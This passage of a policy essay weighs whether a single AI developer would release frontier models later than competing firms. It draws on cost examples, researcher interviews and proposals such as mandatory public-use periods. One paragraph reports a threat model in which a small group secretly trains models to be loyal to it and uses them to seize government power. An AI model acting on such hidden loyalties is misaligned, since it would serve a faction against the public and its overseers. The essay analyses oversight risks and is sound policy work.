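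Shareholders may also push for speed. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases. Yet Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the company announced the 14-day wait and the training delay. One morning's trading doesn't prove that shareholders like caution, and they may have been relieved that the measures were so mild.

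### A public owner

A government or international body might own the sole developer, in which case premise 4 would need replacing. An owner that cared about everyone would also count the harm to outsiders, which is a reason to release more slowly, and the benefit users get beyond what they pay, which is a reason to release sooner.

Suppose the $2 billion model also gives its users $6 billion a year in benefits they don't pay for. A month's delay then costs society $0.67 billion instead of $0.17 billion. If the month of testing spares outsiders $0.1 billion of harm on top of the $0.4 billion it saves the developer, a public-spirited owner releases at once, although a private monopolist would wait. If it spares outsiders $1 billion, the public-spirited owner waits longer than a private monopolist would.

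Real governments have other motives. Officials may expect more blame for a disaster than credit for a cure that arrives a year early, which would make them slow to release a model. A defense ministry might want a military lead and see no reason to release its best model. Nationalization is plausible enough that Anthropic lists it among the risks to its business.

### Selling a weaker model and keeping the best

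A sole developer can sell an older model and use its best one itself. Forethought expects a single project to do more of this because it would have no competitors to keep up with.

A sole developer could have a stronger incentive to release a model because it would earn more from selling it. Suppose preparing a model for sale costs $1 billion, for safeguards, servers and support. A sole developer might earn $10 billion from it. If several developers sold equally good models, competition could push the price down to the cost of running them, and each would fail to recover its $1 billion. They might therefore all prefer not to sell, but in practice someone usually does, because the first seller wins customers who tend to stay.

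Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* similarly argues that a developer with a long lead should sell its best models at a high markup, whereas one with a narrow lead may do better to keep them and build products that its competitors can't match. If this is right, removing rivals could bring the best models out sooner, though at a higher price.

If customers have nowhere else to go, a sole developer may be able to collect most of its monopoly profit by charging a high price for a model one generation behind its best. Selling its best model would then add to that profit only the extra amount customers would pay for the improvement.

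A developer has to weigh that extra profit against the value of using the model internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains that a company can give an internal model access to data and systems it would never open to customers. Suppose serving the $2 billion model to the public would use chips that could otherwise do research worth $0.3 billion a month. Holding the model back for a month of testing is now worth $0.7 billion, slightly more than the $0.67 billion it costs the competing firm, so both developers wait. After testing, the competing firm releases its model, but the sole developer doesn't, because $0.3 billion of research is worth more than $0.17 billion of sales. In this example, the sole developer releases later but develops faster, because its chips do research instead of serving customers.

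### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research abilities for themselves. Of the twenty who gave a clear answer about models able to do AI research, ten thought companies would keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six said it would depend, for example on the company.

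The interviews were about companies with rivals. The last column of the table is an attempt to apply the researchers' reasons to a secure monopoly.

| Reason | Interviews that mention it | With a secure monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| **For keeping the model internal** | | |
| Selling it would help competitors | 12 | Disappears |
| The chips are worth more in research | 10 | Remains |
| Others could copy or misuse it | 6 | Misuse remains, but copying matters less |
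| **For releasing it** | | |
| Companies need revenue and investors, and rivals are releasing theirs | 10 | The need for money remains |
| The government might intervene | 7 | Depends on whether the government owns it |
| Some companies' culture or business model favors openness | 6 | Depends on the owner |
| Customers know of uses that the developer doesn't | 4 | Remains |
| Secrets leak anyway | 3 | Weaker, since no competitor could use them |

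The most common reason for secrecy in the interviews comes from competition. This seriously weakens the view that a monopoly must be more secretive, because a secure monopolist could sell its best model without helping a rival. But it would also lose a reason to release, the fear of falling behind, which one startup founder considered decisive. The sample is small (25 of the 182 researchers invited took part) and not random, so the interviews are more useful for identifying motives than for forecasting.

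The behavior these researchers predicted has since appeared. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic said it had no plan to release a model that seemed more powerful than Mythos, but was not slowing development broadly. By November, Mills reports, both Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far stronger than their public ones, and some people there were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Both companies have close rivals, so slow release alongside fast development does not require a sole developer. A sole developer could, however, maintain the gap between its internal and public models for longer.

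The gap may also widen as progress speeds up. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, argues that preparing a model for the public takes effort away from building its successor. This preparation includes filters against misuse, contracts with cloud companies, and training in skills that don't help with AI research, such as slide design. A leading company expects to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling today's model. A secure monopolist would feel little urgency to be first, but it would still have to put effort into preparing a release.

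### Would a later release be better?

The main argument for a later release is that it leaves time to find and fix dangerous faults and for the public to decide how it wants AI to be used. Some of the employees Mills describes doubt that anyone can make the strongest current models safe enough to release. For them, a developer that could hold such a model back without losing customers would be a great improvement.

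But a slower release would also delay the model's benefits. Amodei, who wants a slower pace, believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If release slows but development doesn't, the developer might still use its models to discover drugs, but patients would depend on that one organization choosing to work on their disease.

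Outsiders also learn less about a model they can't use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) finds that internal use faces limited outside oversight, and proposes that companies report what their internal models can do, how they use them, and what safeguards and rules apply. California law requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use, Pistillo reports, but it is unclear whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal use.

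Forethought worries most that an organization with much better AI than anyone else could use it to gain even more power, and that few outsiders would have the expertise to notice. In the worst case, a small group could secretly train the models to be loyal to it and use them to seize control of the government. Competing developers make this harder because each has the skill and motive to expose the others.

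Patel proposes a rule that would deal with several of these problems. A company could not use a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use it for 90 days. The company could take as long as it needed to add safeguards before release. Patel reasons that if a company can't trust a model with the public, it shouldn't trust it to design the next one. The rule would give even a sole developer a strong reason to release, because it could not use an unreleased model for the research that made the model worth withholding. The rule would also put pressure on the company to declare a model safe too early, so someone other than the developer would have to check its safety.

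Amodei's version is a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days without the requirement to release. It would slow development but leave the public no better informed. Anthropic's voluntary waiting period is only 14 days, which Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismisses as far too little to matter.

Forethought suggests another possibility, in which a single project would do only the initial training and safety tests, then share models close to its best with several companies that would adapt them and compete to sell access. Customers would get some of the benefits of competition without a race to train the most powerful model. But Forethought acknowledges that the project would share its models because of a policy, which whoever controlled the project could change. A company that must sell its best model to survive can't choose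 to withhold it.

Forethought concludes, with great uncertainty, that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good. That judgment depends partly on its estimate that the chance of disaster from misaligned AI is below 10 percent. Someone who puts the chance at 50 percent could accept all of Forethought's points about power and still prefer one developer, if it would slow development and not just release.
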